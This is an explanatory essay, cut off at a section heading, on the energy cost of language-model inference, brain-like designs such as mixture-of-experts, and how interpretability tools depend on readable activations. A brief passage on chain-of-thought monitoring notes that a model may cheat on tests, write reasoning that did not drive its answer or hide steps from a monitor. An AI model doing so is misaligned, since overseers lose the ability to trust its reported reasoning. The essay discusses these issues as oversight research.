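# Energy efficiency, brain-like AI architectures and interpretability

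## Where AI's energy goes and what interpretability tools need

Large language models are programs that predict text, and they run on chips that can draw around 700 watts each. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a model is computing by reading and altering the numbers inside it. Most interpretability tools for language models were developed around one design, the transformer. Engineers who want to slow the fast growth in AI's electricity use have proposed replacing parts of that design, and many of their proposals imitate the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Whether people could still interpret a model built that way depends on which part of the transformer changes and what each tool needs from that part.

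### One step of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one new token at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. To produce a token, a transformer turns the latest token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices of weights and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, and the cycle repeats with that token as input. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.

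A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on the current token alone, while attention brings in information from earlier ones. For every token, attention computes three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far and takes an average of their values, in which high scores count for more. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, a paper on a brain-inspired language model, write this as

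o_t = Σ_s exp(q_t · k_s) v_s / Σ_s exp(q_t · k_s)

where q, k and v are the three vectors, t is the current token and s runs over every token up to t. Old keys and values never change, so the program stores them. The store, known as the KV cache, grows with each token. (Linear attention, which a later section covers, replaces it with a state of fixed size.)

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights again at every step. Decode uses most of the energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill's share was negligible and that each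 extra output token used about 1.7 joules in its tests.

### What the energy pays for

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If such a model has 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, they fill 70 gigabytes. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models keep the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor, because the processor itself has little room. The shared cache on NVIDIA's A100, for example, holds 40 megabytes. So at every decode step, all 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits, have to move from memory to the arithmetic units.

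For NVIDIA's H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 11.68 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit that comes from memory and 0.52 for each 16-bit arithmetic operation. For the older A100, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives 13.1 and 0.70. Of those 13.1 picojoules, 4.6 are used in the memory chip and 8.5 in moving the bit across the GPU, so a better memory chip alone could save at most about a third of the energy. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers uses even less energy than 16-bit arithmetic. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports a rate for the H800, a close relative of the H100, that works out at about 0.17 picojoules per 8-bit operation.

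At batch size 1, when the chip serves a single request, reading the weights takes 560 billion × 11.68 picojoules, or 6.5 joules per token. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, and these 140 billion operations take 0.07 joules at 16-bit precision or 0.02 joules at 8-bit. Reading the weights therefore uses roughly 90 to 270 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

At batch size 64, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to 64 requests. Every request still needs its own arithmetic, but its share of the energy for reading weights falls to 0.10 joules. The requests can't share a KV cache, because each conversation has its own history. A model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B (80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers) keeps about 0.16 megabytes per past token at 8 bits. With 10,000 tokens of history, generating each new token requires reading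 1.6 gigabytes from the cache, which takes 0.15 joules.

| Energy per output token | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 6.5 J | 0.10 J |
| Multiplying by the weights | 0.02–0.07 J | 0.02–0.07 J |
| Reading 10,000 stored tokens | 0.15 J | 0.15 J |

The total falls by a factor of 20 or a little more, and the key-value cache is now the largest item. The cache for 64 such histories fills 105 gigabytes, more than the model does. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the cache can rival the model in size. The survey puts the energy of an off-chip memory access at roughly 100 times that of an on-chip one. On the A100 the ratio is much smaller, about 8 compared with the small store beside each core and 3 compared with the shared cache. Decoding uses so much energy at small batches mostly because each weight is used for so little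 computation once it arrives.

These figures add up the energy used by individual components, and real chips use more. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, measured whole GPU boards and fitted a formula with terms for weights, cached tokens and elapsed time. The coefficients are about 0.12 joules per gigabyte of weights, 0.18 to 0.19 joules per gigabyte of cached tokens, and, on the chip closest to the H100, 139 watts for as long as the token takes. For the example at batch size 1, the formula gives 8.4 joules for the weights and, if the memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, another 2.4 for elapsed time. This is an extrapolation, because the tests covered models of 7 and 14 billion weights at 16 bits, mostly in batches of 4 to 32. Small batches also waste arithmetic, because GPUs multiply in blocks of fixed size and fill the empty places with zeros.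 Karfakis and colleagues found that for a model of 8 billion weights, this padding and the data movement it causes took up to a fifth of the energy that depends on activity.

Vartziotis and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the same prices. In their model arithmetic takes the larger share of energy for most of the systems they consider. I think two assumptions produce this

 result. They count six operations per weight per token, the usual figure for training, where generating text takes two. They also fit a factor to measured data under which a model of 24 billion weights reads only about a tenth of them per token, and a lone request cannot do that on a chip with megabytes of cache. Batching explains the data more easily. One measured 70-billion-weight model in their comparison used 0.18 watt-hours for a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out. That is 1.3 joules per output token,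 when fetching 16-bit weights afresh each time would cost 13.

Direct measurements show the same effect on a smaller scale. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ran 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs and found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Part of the saving comes from idle power, which a GPU draws while it waits for memory. But larger batches make each user wait longer, and memory capacity limits their size.

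How much energy a brain-like design could save depends heavily on batch size. In the example, a design that removed all weight traffic would save over 95% of the energy at batch size 1 and about a third at batch size 64. Phones and robots are in the first situation. As Ma and Patterson note, mobile devices serve a single user and so run small batches. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing weights, estimates that a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits uses about 0.12 joules per token on a specialized chip, and on its assumptions arithmetic accounts for less than 0.02% of that. Data centers already get much of the saving by batching. They also use power in ways that changing the model's arithmetic would not directly affect. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPUs take about 41% of a frontier AI data center's peak power, with the rest going to other server parts, networking, cooling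 and losses.

### What engineers borrow from the brain

The brain has a similar problem. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a paper on vision, cites a finding that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. Several features reduce the brain's energy use. Activity is sparse: *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* gives a rough estimate of one pulse, or spike, per neuron per second, so about 99.9% of neurons are silent in any given millisecond. Signals are events, so signaling uses energy mainly when something happens. Neurons carry an internal state from one moment to the next instead of rereading a stored history. The connections that do the computing also store memory, so the brain doesn't need to fetch it from elsewhere. Much of the computing inside a cell is analog, done by voltages and chemistry, although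 *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* describes the spikes between cells as effectively digital.

Engineers can adopt these features separately, so systems can be brain-like to different degrees. A mixture-of-experts model skips most of its blocks for each token but is otherwise an ordinary transformer. Linear attention adds a persistent state. Neuromorphic chips put memory beside the computing units and work mainly when events arrive, and analog in-memory computing multiplies by weights where they are stored. Purdue University's *Rethinking AI hardware to meet growing energy demands* (2026) presents several of these approaches as answers to the "memory wall", the time and energy spent moving data between processor and memory. Pan and colleagues' model combines a compressed running memory with selective attention, and it can encode its activations either as spikes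 for a neuromorphic chip or as 8-bit numbers for a GPU.

A feature borrowed from the brain saves energy only if the hardware can exploit it. On the A100, an operation on padding zeros uses 0.37 picojoules, compared with 0.70 for a useful one. A network whose activations are 99% zero would therefore save at most about half its arithmetic energy on such a chip. It would save none of the energy used to move weights unless the software skipped fetching the weights it didn't need.

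### How the tools work

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. The basic unit is the feature, a property the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually describe a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

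The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher collects activations from one layer for a few thousand labeled inputs, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier on them. The classifier is usually linear and computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation vector, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe does well on new inputs, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered for behavior. A linear probe needs only one multiplication per entry of h, which makes it attractive as a live monitor.

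Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. Reading neurons one by one doesn't reliably reveal the rest, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can assign them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If one direction lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron takes part in all three concepts and the second neuron in two. When one concept is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a cutoff at zero removes the negative readings. The scheme works well as long as concepts seldom occur together, since two active at once weaken each other's reading to 0.5. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for vastly more directions than neurons,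 all nearly at right angles to one another.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo this packing. It expands an activation vector h into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), and then rebuilds the original as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.) Training minimizes |h − ĥ|² + λΣf, which rewards rebuilding h accurately while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each nonzero entry corresponds to one direction, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. Many of these directions are monosemantic, or nearly so, meaning they respond to only one concept. Other sets of directions are possible, though. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained autoencoders found different individual directions, although the broader subspaces containing them were reproducible.

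Researchers use circuit tracing to find how features or components combine to produce an output. They treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and weights as connections, and look for the smallest part of it that performs a given task. Because every layer adds its result to the residual stream, they can split an output into contributions from each earlier component, follow the largest ones back toward the input and discard the rest. A well-known case concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small language model uses a group of interacting attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) to complete this one with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one to the output.

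A traced circuit is a hypothesis that researchers test by intervening on the model. Ablation, the least precise intervention, sets a component's activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream to see whether the model's behavior changes. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy a single activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second output changes to match the first. The result can depend on the choice of the second prompt and on how researchers score the output. A small effect also does not necessarily mean that a component was unused, because other components can compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which later components partly took over after researchers disabled an attention head.

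Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model or a person can monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test, without access to activations or a theory of how the network represents anything. However, a model may write steps that did not determine its answer, or leave out steps that did. The text should still be informative on hard problems, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can perform only so many steps in sequence before it must emit a token. A longer chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written tokens, where a monitor can see it, though the model might write those steps in a form that people misread.

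### Five requirements

These tools rest on five properties that an ordinary transformer on a digital chip largely has, and that other designs may lack.

1. Researchers can read out the internal state. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing all take activations as their input. On a GPU these are numbers in memory that a program can copy. Where a quantity exists only as a voltage or a current, somebody has to build a converter to measure it, and converters use energy.

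2. Researchers can repeat a run exactly. Patching attributes a changed output to the one activation that changed, which is safe only if nothing else did. Even GPUs don't guarantee this by default, because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can vary with the batch size. Software can fix the order, usually at some cost in speed. If the noise comes from the physics of the device, researchers have to average over many runs instead.

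3. Researchers can alter the state to test causes. Without this, a probe or a circuit diagram remains a correlation. It takes more than read access: the experimenter has to write a chosen value into a chosen place and let the computation carry on from there.

4. The weights stay fixed, and people can copy them. A probe trained this month reads next month's activations correctly only if the network still represents things the same way. Copying lets researchers study one instance in a laboratory and apply the findings to every other instance in service. A system that goes on learning during use, or whose weights vary from one chip to the next, would need new tools or regular recalibration.

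5. Reasoning appears as text. Chain-of-thought monitors have nothing to read otherwise. Of the five properties this one has the most visible energy cost. Chung and colleagues ran the same 32-billion-weight model, Qwen 3 32B, in two modes on one B200. In ordinary conversation with reasoning off, it wrote 627 tokens per response on average and used 95 joules. On problem-solving tasks with reasoning on, it wrote 7,035 tokens and used 2,192 joules, because there were 11 times as many tokens and because their longer histories filled the memory and forced smaller batches. The tasks differed as well as the mode, so the gap is not purely the price of written reasoning, but a design that could do the same thinking without writing it down would have a good deal of energy to save.

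## How strong the pressure to save energy is

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and expects AI-focused sites to triple their use in that time. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects 2,354 TWh for 2035. Forecasts for single countries vary a lot. For the United States alone, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 521 to 843 TWh by 2030 in June 2026, according to the consultancy Stout. The IEA's 2025 projection for the same country and year was 426 TWh, which Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* lists among the credible estimates.

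The IEA estimates that the energy AI uses per task has fallen at least tenfold a year. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%. AI-focused data centers still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Part of the reason is that the tasks changed. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the tasks had stayed the same, a tenfold drop in energy per task would mean that the data centers ran 15 times as many.

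The pressure to adopt new hardware depends on how much an operator gains by using less electricity. That gain depends on whether the operator pays for the electricity it uses, has a fixed supply, or relies on a battery. Fast growth alone doesn't create this pressure.

### Electricity as a bill

Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical American site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power, the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A year's supply comes to

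1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 h × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

out of total costs of $8.5 billion, or 7%. Servers take 60%, according to theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, an analyst's essay that draws on this model. An older estimate for a single chip is similar. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, set about $3,000 of electricity over five years against a price of $30,000 for an H100.

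Suppose a new chip does the same work with half the energy, and the site can buy all the power it wants. The operator would save $0.3 billion a year, or 3.5% of its total costs. Servers cost about $5.1 billion a year, so the saving would disappear if servers with the new chip cost 6% more.

An unbuilt site could save more, because halving its power would also reduce the cooling and substations it needs. TheCUBE Research cites a construction cost of $17.6 million per megawatt. At that price, construction comes to about $2.3 billion a year when spread out at Epoch AI's rate for buildings. If halving the power also halved this cost, the total saving would reach 17%, enough to justify servers that cost a quarter more. This is an upper bound, because many construction costs don't shrink in proportion to power.

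TheCUBE Research objects that electricity's small share of costs is misleading, because the operator doesn't control the price. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the auction price for keeping power plants available rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29. For the example site, that increase adds about $0.12 billion a year, or 1.4% of total costs. Location makes a bigger difference. At the standard Irish business rate, more than three times the Finnish one, electricity would make up about 21% of the site's costs. However, large buyers negotiate better terms and can build elsewhere.

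### Electricity as a fixed allowance

Saving energy is worth more when a site can't get more power at any reasonable price. In NVIDIA's keynote (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang described every data center as power constrained: "A one gigawatt factory will never become two."

Suppose the same site sells its output for $12 billion a year and could sell twice as much at the same price. If its chips needed half the energy, the operator could install twice as many.

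| Billions of dollars a year | Today's chips | Half the energy, power plentiful | Half the energy, site capped at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Servers | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Other costs | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Profit | 3.5 | 3.8 | 10.4 |

The same invention is worth $0.3 billion a year in one case and almost $7 billion in the other. Extra networking and maintenance costs and a fall in prices as output grew would reduce the second figure, but not by enough to close the gap. A change to the model that halved the work existing machines do per token would be better still, because the operator wouldn't have to buy more servers. It would also pay well without a cap.

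*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports an insurance broker's finding that power to American data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown only 2%. The gap is less alarming than it looks because data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. At that size, 19% growth takes up roughly 1% of the grid, half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates held, data center growth would take up all the capacity added each year by about 2030.

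For now, the shortage is in grid connections. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity but can't connect new plants and data centers quickly enough. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Politics adds to the delay. Arshad reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

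Operators can avoid some of this pressure by generating their own power. TheCUBE Research cites an estimate that gas power generated on site costs 17 to 24% more than grid power in its fifth year. That adds less than 2% to the example site's total costs. Delivery is a bigger problem, because gas turbines are in short supply, according to the IEA. The agency also calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. Operators can also partly shut down data centers at peak times. If this cut the data centers' annual consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid could accommodate another 76 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky.

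Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up with demand, because energy costs little relative to hardware and a company that can afford the chips can afford to power them. If that is right, the cap mostly means a delay of a few years at each site. During those years an operator will pay a lot for efficiency, but only if it can buy it now. A chip technology that still needs a factory process and a compiler may well not be ready until after the site is connected to the grid.

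### Electricity from a battery

A phone's battery limits how much text a model can generate between charges, and building more power plants doesn't change that. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. *Any-Rate* estimates that a 7-billion-weight model on a specialized chip uses 0.12 joules per token. At that rate, a full charge would be enough for 450,000 tokens if the phone did nothing else. One reasoning answer of 7,000 tokens would use 1.6% of the charge, and an agent that wrote a million tokens would need more than two full charges.

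Heat also limits the speed. A phone has no fan, so if it uses more than a few watts for long, it becomes unpleasantly hot to hold. At 3 watts, this model could generate 25 tokens a second, while a model ten times the size would generate only two or three.

In a robot, the motors usually use more energy than the computer. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, motors that average 400 watts and a computer that draws 100 watts can run for four hours. Halving the computer's power would add 27 minutes, a useful but modest gain. The same saving would help far more in a small drone, or in a sensor that has to listen all day on a coin-sized battery.

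Small devices such as phones can't save energy by batching, so the case for brain-like hardware is strongest for them. But the most capable models are least likely to run on these devices, because a phone can send hard requests to a data center. Low-energy chips could therefore take over the market for small devices without changing how frontier models work.

### The argument that digital chips will run out of room

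Some engineers think that data centers will need new hardware too, because ordinary chips can't keep improving. Intel's neuromorphic research group, directed by Mike Davies, made this case in April 2024 when the company announced Hala Point, its largest brain-inspired computer. Intel said that the cost of AI computing was "rising at unsustainable rates" and that "the industry needs fundamentally new approaches capable of scaling." The abstract of a talk for the MIT AI Hardware Program describes neuromorphic chips as a rethinking of computers "from transistors up".

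Mytton also warns that AI labs can't repeat an energy saving from the 2010s. Digital services grew quickly in that decade without using much more electricity, largely because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to modern cloud facilities. AI labs have used such facilities from the start.

Physics does set a limit. Ho and colleagues estimated it by splitting the energy of one digital operation into two parts, switching transistors and charging wires:

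E = n·Q + n·C·L·V²

Here n is the number of transistors that switch per operation, each with its own wire, and Q is the heat that one switch releases. C is a wire's capacitance per meter, L is its length and V is the voltage. Each of these quantities has a minimum. Q, for instance, can't be less than the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit, and a reliable switch probably needs 10 to 100 times that. The researchers drew values at random from plausible ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, that is about 200 times as efficient as an H100.

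Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the current rate of improvement in AI hardware as roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit, a 200-fold gain over the 2022 H100, in about 2038. The 200-fold estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, which moves the date to 2033 or 2043. Language models could reach a limit earlier, because the calculation mainly counts wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips. It also excludes analog chips, computing inside memory and reversible logic, which advocates of new hardware see as ways around the limit.

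The advocates are right that conventional chips have an efficiency limit, but that is a weak reason to switch soon, because even the early date for reaching it is years away and the remaining gains are large.

### What is left to try first

NVIDIA claims gains much larger than 40% a year. *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports that its Blackwell systems deliver up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous Hopper generation on one model, and that the newer Rubin systems deliver up to 10 times as many as Blackwell on another. These are a seller's best cases. They also combine several improvements, including lower-precision numbers, faster links between chips and better software, whereas Epoch AI's rate describes the hardware. But an operator benefits from all of these improvements together.

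Lower precision alone can save a lot of energy. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data a chip has to fetch. For the 70-billion-weight model in the previous section, serving one request at a time, this would cut the energy for reading weights from 6.5 joules per token to about 3.3. The proportional saving is even larger for arithmetic, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Huang says that NVIDIA's 4-bit format causes no loss of precision when running models, and that the company has also used it for training.

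Smaller models save energy in the same way, by having fewer weights to read. Better cooling saves less. NVIDIA gives total site power as 1.25 times the power used for computing with Blackwell and 1.1 times with Rubin, a 12% reduction in site power for the same power used for computing.

Chipmakers are also borrowing ideas from the brain without giving up digital logic. Imec, a Belgian chip research center, plans to stack transistors on top of each other and put memory directly on the processor, according to the technology news site IO+. Data would then travel a shorter distance across the chip, and on the A100 that travel uses nearly two thirds of the energy of a memory access.

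Prasad, Kim and Wagner estimate in *Powering Data* (2026) that better chips, cooling and model designs together can cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 40, though they doubt that this will fully offset growing demand. New supply has to meet the remaining demand. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Small nuclear reactors are further off. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA counts conditional deals for 45 gigawatts, up from 25 at the end of 2024, but no such reactor has yet supplied a Western grid.

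These remedies, except for switching models, barely affect interpretability. A 4-bit transformer on a liquid-cooled GPU still has activations that a program can copy and change, and it still writes its reasoning as text. Researchers might need to retrain a probe after the precision changes, but that takes little work.

### The hardware lottery

A new kind of chip also has to overcome the advantage of the old one. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

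Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the essential algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them badly. It took about two decades for researchers to find that GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, ran them well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hooker worried that the next good idea would find it harder to succeed, because chips were becoming specialized for the networks that were already successful. Capsule networks, a design meant to represent how parts form a whole, were an early example, because their operations ran slowly on chips built for large matrix multiplications.

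Events since 2020 have mostly borne this out. NVIDIA built a "Transformer Engine" into its Hopper chips. Huang calls the company's software libraries its "crown jewels", and in March 2026 he said he saw at least $1 trillion of demand for its systems through 2027. Transformers get the best chips, which gives researchers a strong reason to keep building transformers, and chip designers then optimize for those.

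NVIDIA has competitors. Mytton quotes Amazon's report that its Trainium3 chip is nearly fully subscribed. But Trainium is also a digital chip designed for large matrix multiplications, so its success weakens NVIDIA's position more than the transformer's.

Designs that reduce to the same operations can escape the lottery. A lab can test a mixture-of-experts model or linear attention on the machines it already owns. A spiking or analog design may need a new chip, compiler and training method all at once, and nobody can judge any of them properly until the others work. Unconventional AI, a startup covered in a later section, is attempting this with analog hardware. Digital chips are also becoming more efficient. At 40% a year, they improve more than fivefold in five years, so a chip that is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs but takes five years to reach the market would arrive less than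 twice as efficient as its competition.

Much of the lock-in comes from software, and AI agents now write a great deal of software, so moving a model to an unfamiliar chip could become easier than it was when Hooker wrote. But agents can't speed up chip manufacturing and testing nearly as much.

### Would efficiency reduce electricity use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Economists call it a rebound when increased use cancels part of the saving from greater efficiency. In Jevons's paradox, the increase is larger than the saving, so total use rises. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this an example of the paradox.

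Whether efficiency gains reduce total energy use depends on elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in proportion to energy per token, total energy use stays level at an elasticity of 1 and grows at higher elasticities. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an economics paper that uses data from two large marketplaces for AI models, estimates short-run elasticities just above 1 and concludes that the scope for the Jevons paradox is limited. This is consistent with the growth in spending, because models also became more capable as prices fell, and people would have bought more even at a constant price. Long-run elasticity could be higher, since companies take time to find new uses for cheap tokens.

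If a technology saves only energy, the drop in total energy use depends more on electricity's share of costs than on the exact elasticity of demand. Electricity is 7% of the example site's costs, so halving electricity use lowers the price of a token by at most about 3.5%. With an elasticity of 1.1, demand grows by 4% and total energy use falls to 52% of what it was, so almost all of the saving remains. But at a site with a power cap, where the pressure to save energy is greatest, the operator uses the freed power to run more chips, so electricity use doesn't fall.

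### Where chips are scarcer than power

China's position is close to the reverse of America's. After touring the country's AI hubs, the analyst Rui Ma wrote that people there treated energy availability "as a given" (Fortune, 2025). Advanced chips are harder to get, because the United States restricts exports of the chips and of the equipment for making them.

An operator with spare power and a fixed stock of chips gains a lot from a model that needs less computation or memory per token, and little from a chip that only draws fewer watts. This favors mixture-of-experts models and linear attention, which reduce the work done on ordinary chips. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory could push American labs the same way, and the IEA expects it to last through at least the end of 2027.

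Export limits also weaken the hardware lottery. A Chinese company that can't rely on NVIDIA has to adapt its software to domestic chips anyway, so trying an unusual design takes less extra effort. Some neuromorphic and analog chips might also appeal because they don't always need the most advanced manufacturing, the part of the supply chain that China finds hardest to replace. But they would have to produce more output per chip than the domestic GPUs they replaced, not just use less power.

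## Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network

Sparse activity is the brain-like feature that AI companies have adopted most widely. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits the feed-forward part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoE the dominant choice for scaling language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese labs that publish their models' weights, use it. The model skips whole experts, but each expert that runs still uses all its weights.

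### How routing works

Each expert is a small feed-forward network. It multiplies its input x by two matrices, combines the results into a list of intermediate numbers (its neurons), and multiplies those by a third matrix to get an output as long as x. A router picks the experts. It is usually a single matrix with one row r_i for each expert, and it scores expert i as s_i = r_i · x. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, a set called T here, and combines their outputs:

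g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j∈T} exp(s_j)

y = Σ_{i∈T} g_i E_i(x) + E_shared(x)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the chip does not use the other two. The last term is a shared expert, which some models run for every token. The model adds the result y to the residual stream, as it would the output of a dense layer.

Without intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers push the router to spread the load. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, reports that the model's router adds a correction to each expert's score when it picks the top 16, but not when it weights their outputs. An expert may therefore run partly because training had to even out the load, and not only because it suits the token.

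### What one model saves

The largest model in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. Each of its 61 layers has 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 66 million in all, so the experts hold 1.55 trillion of the total. For each token, six routed experts and the shared one run in each layer, using 28 billion weights. The remaining 21 billion are in attention and other parts that always run.

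At two operations per weight, V4-Pro uses 98 billion operations per token instead of the 3.2 trillion that running all its weights would take, a 97% reduction. But a much smaller dense model could probably match its quality, so the real reduction is probably smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an older example with a fairer baseline. Mixtral uses 13 billion of its 47 billion weights per token, and it matched the quality of the dense Llama 2 70B with about a fifth of the arithmetic.

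Batching works less well for an MoE model, because different requests need different experts. In V4-Pro, each request uses six routed experts in every layer. If the choices are independent and evenly spread, 64 requests will need

384 × (1 − (1 − 6/384)^64) ≈ 244

different experts per layer, and the chips have to read all of them. For each expert to process 64 tokens at a time, the operator would have to batch 4,096 requests.

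The table uses the H100 energy figures from the first section. It counts routed experts at 4 bits per weight, as DeepSeek stores them, and assumes 8 bits for everything else. It leaves out the key-value cache and the energy of sending data between chips.

| Joules per output token | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro: reading weights | 3.4 | 0.75 | 0.018 |
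| V4-Pro: arithmetic | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Dense model of equal size: reading weights | 75 | 1.17 | 0.018 |
| Dense model of equal size: arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

V4-Pro uses about 1/22 as much energy as the dense model at batch size 1, 1/2 as much at 64 and 1/16 as much at 4,096. The savings come mainly from less memory traffic when there is one request, and from less arithmetic when there are thousands. Between those extremes the model saves less, because it has to read most of its experts from memory while each one processes only a few tokens.

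The operator still has to keep every expert in fast memory. The router can't select a layer's experts until the previous layer has finished, and within about 300 tokens a layer will have used 99% of its experts. V4-Pro reads 12 gigabytes of routed experts per token. GPU memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second can supply them in 3 milliseconds, but a solid-state drive at 7 gigabytes per second would take 1.7 seconds. All the weights take up about 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100.

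Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights in total and 104 billion active. It runs 16 of 896 routed experts per layer (Moonshot, *Kimi K3*, 2026). In its launch post, Kimi (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators. The model's size is a problem for the argument that brain-like designs suit phones, because a phone would gain the most from skipping experts but doesn't have the memory to store them.

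### Whole blocks and scattered zeros

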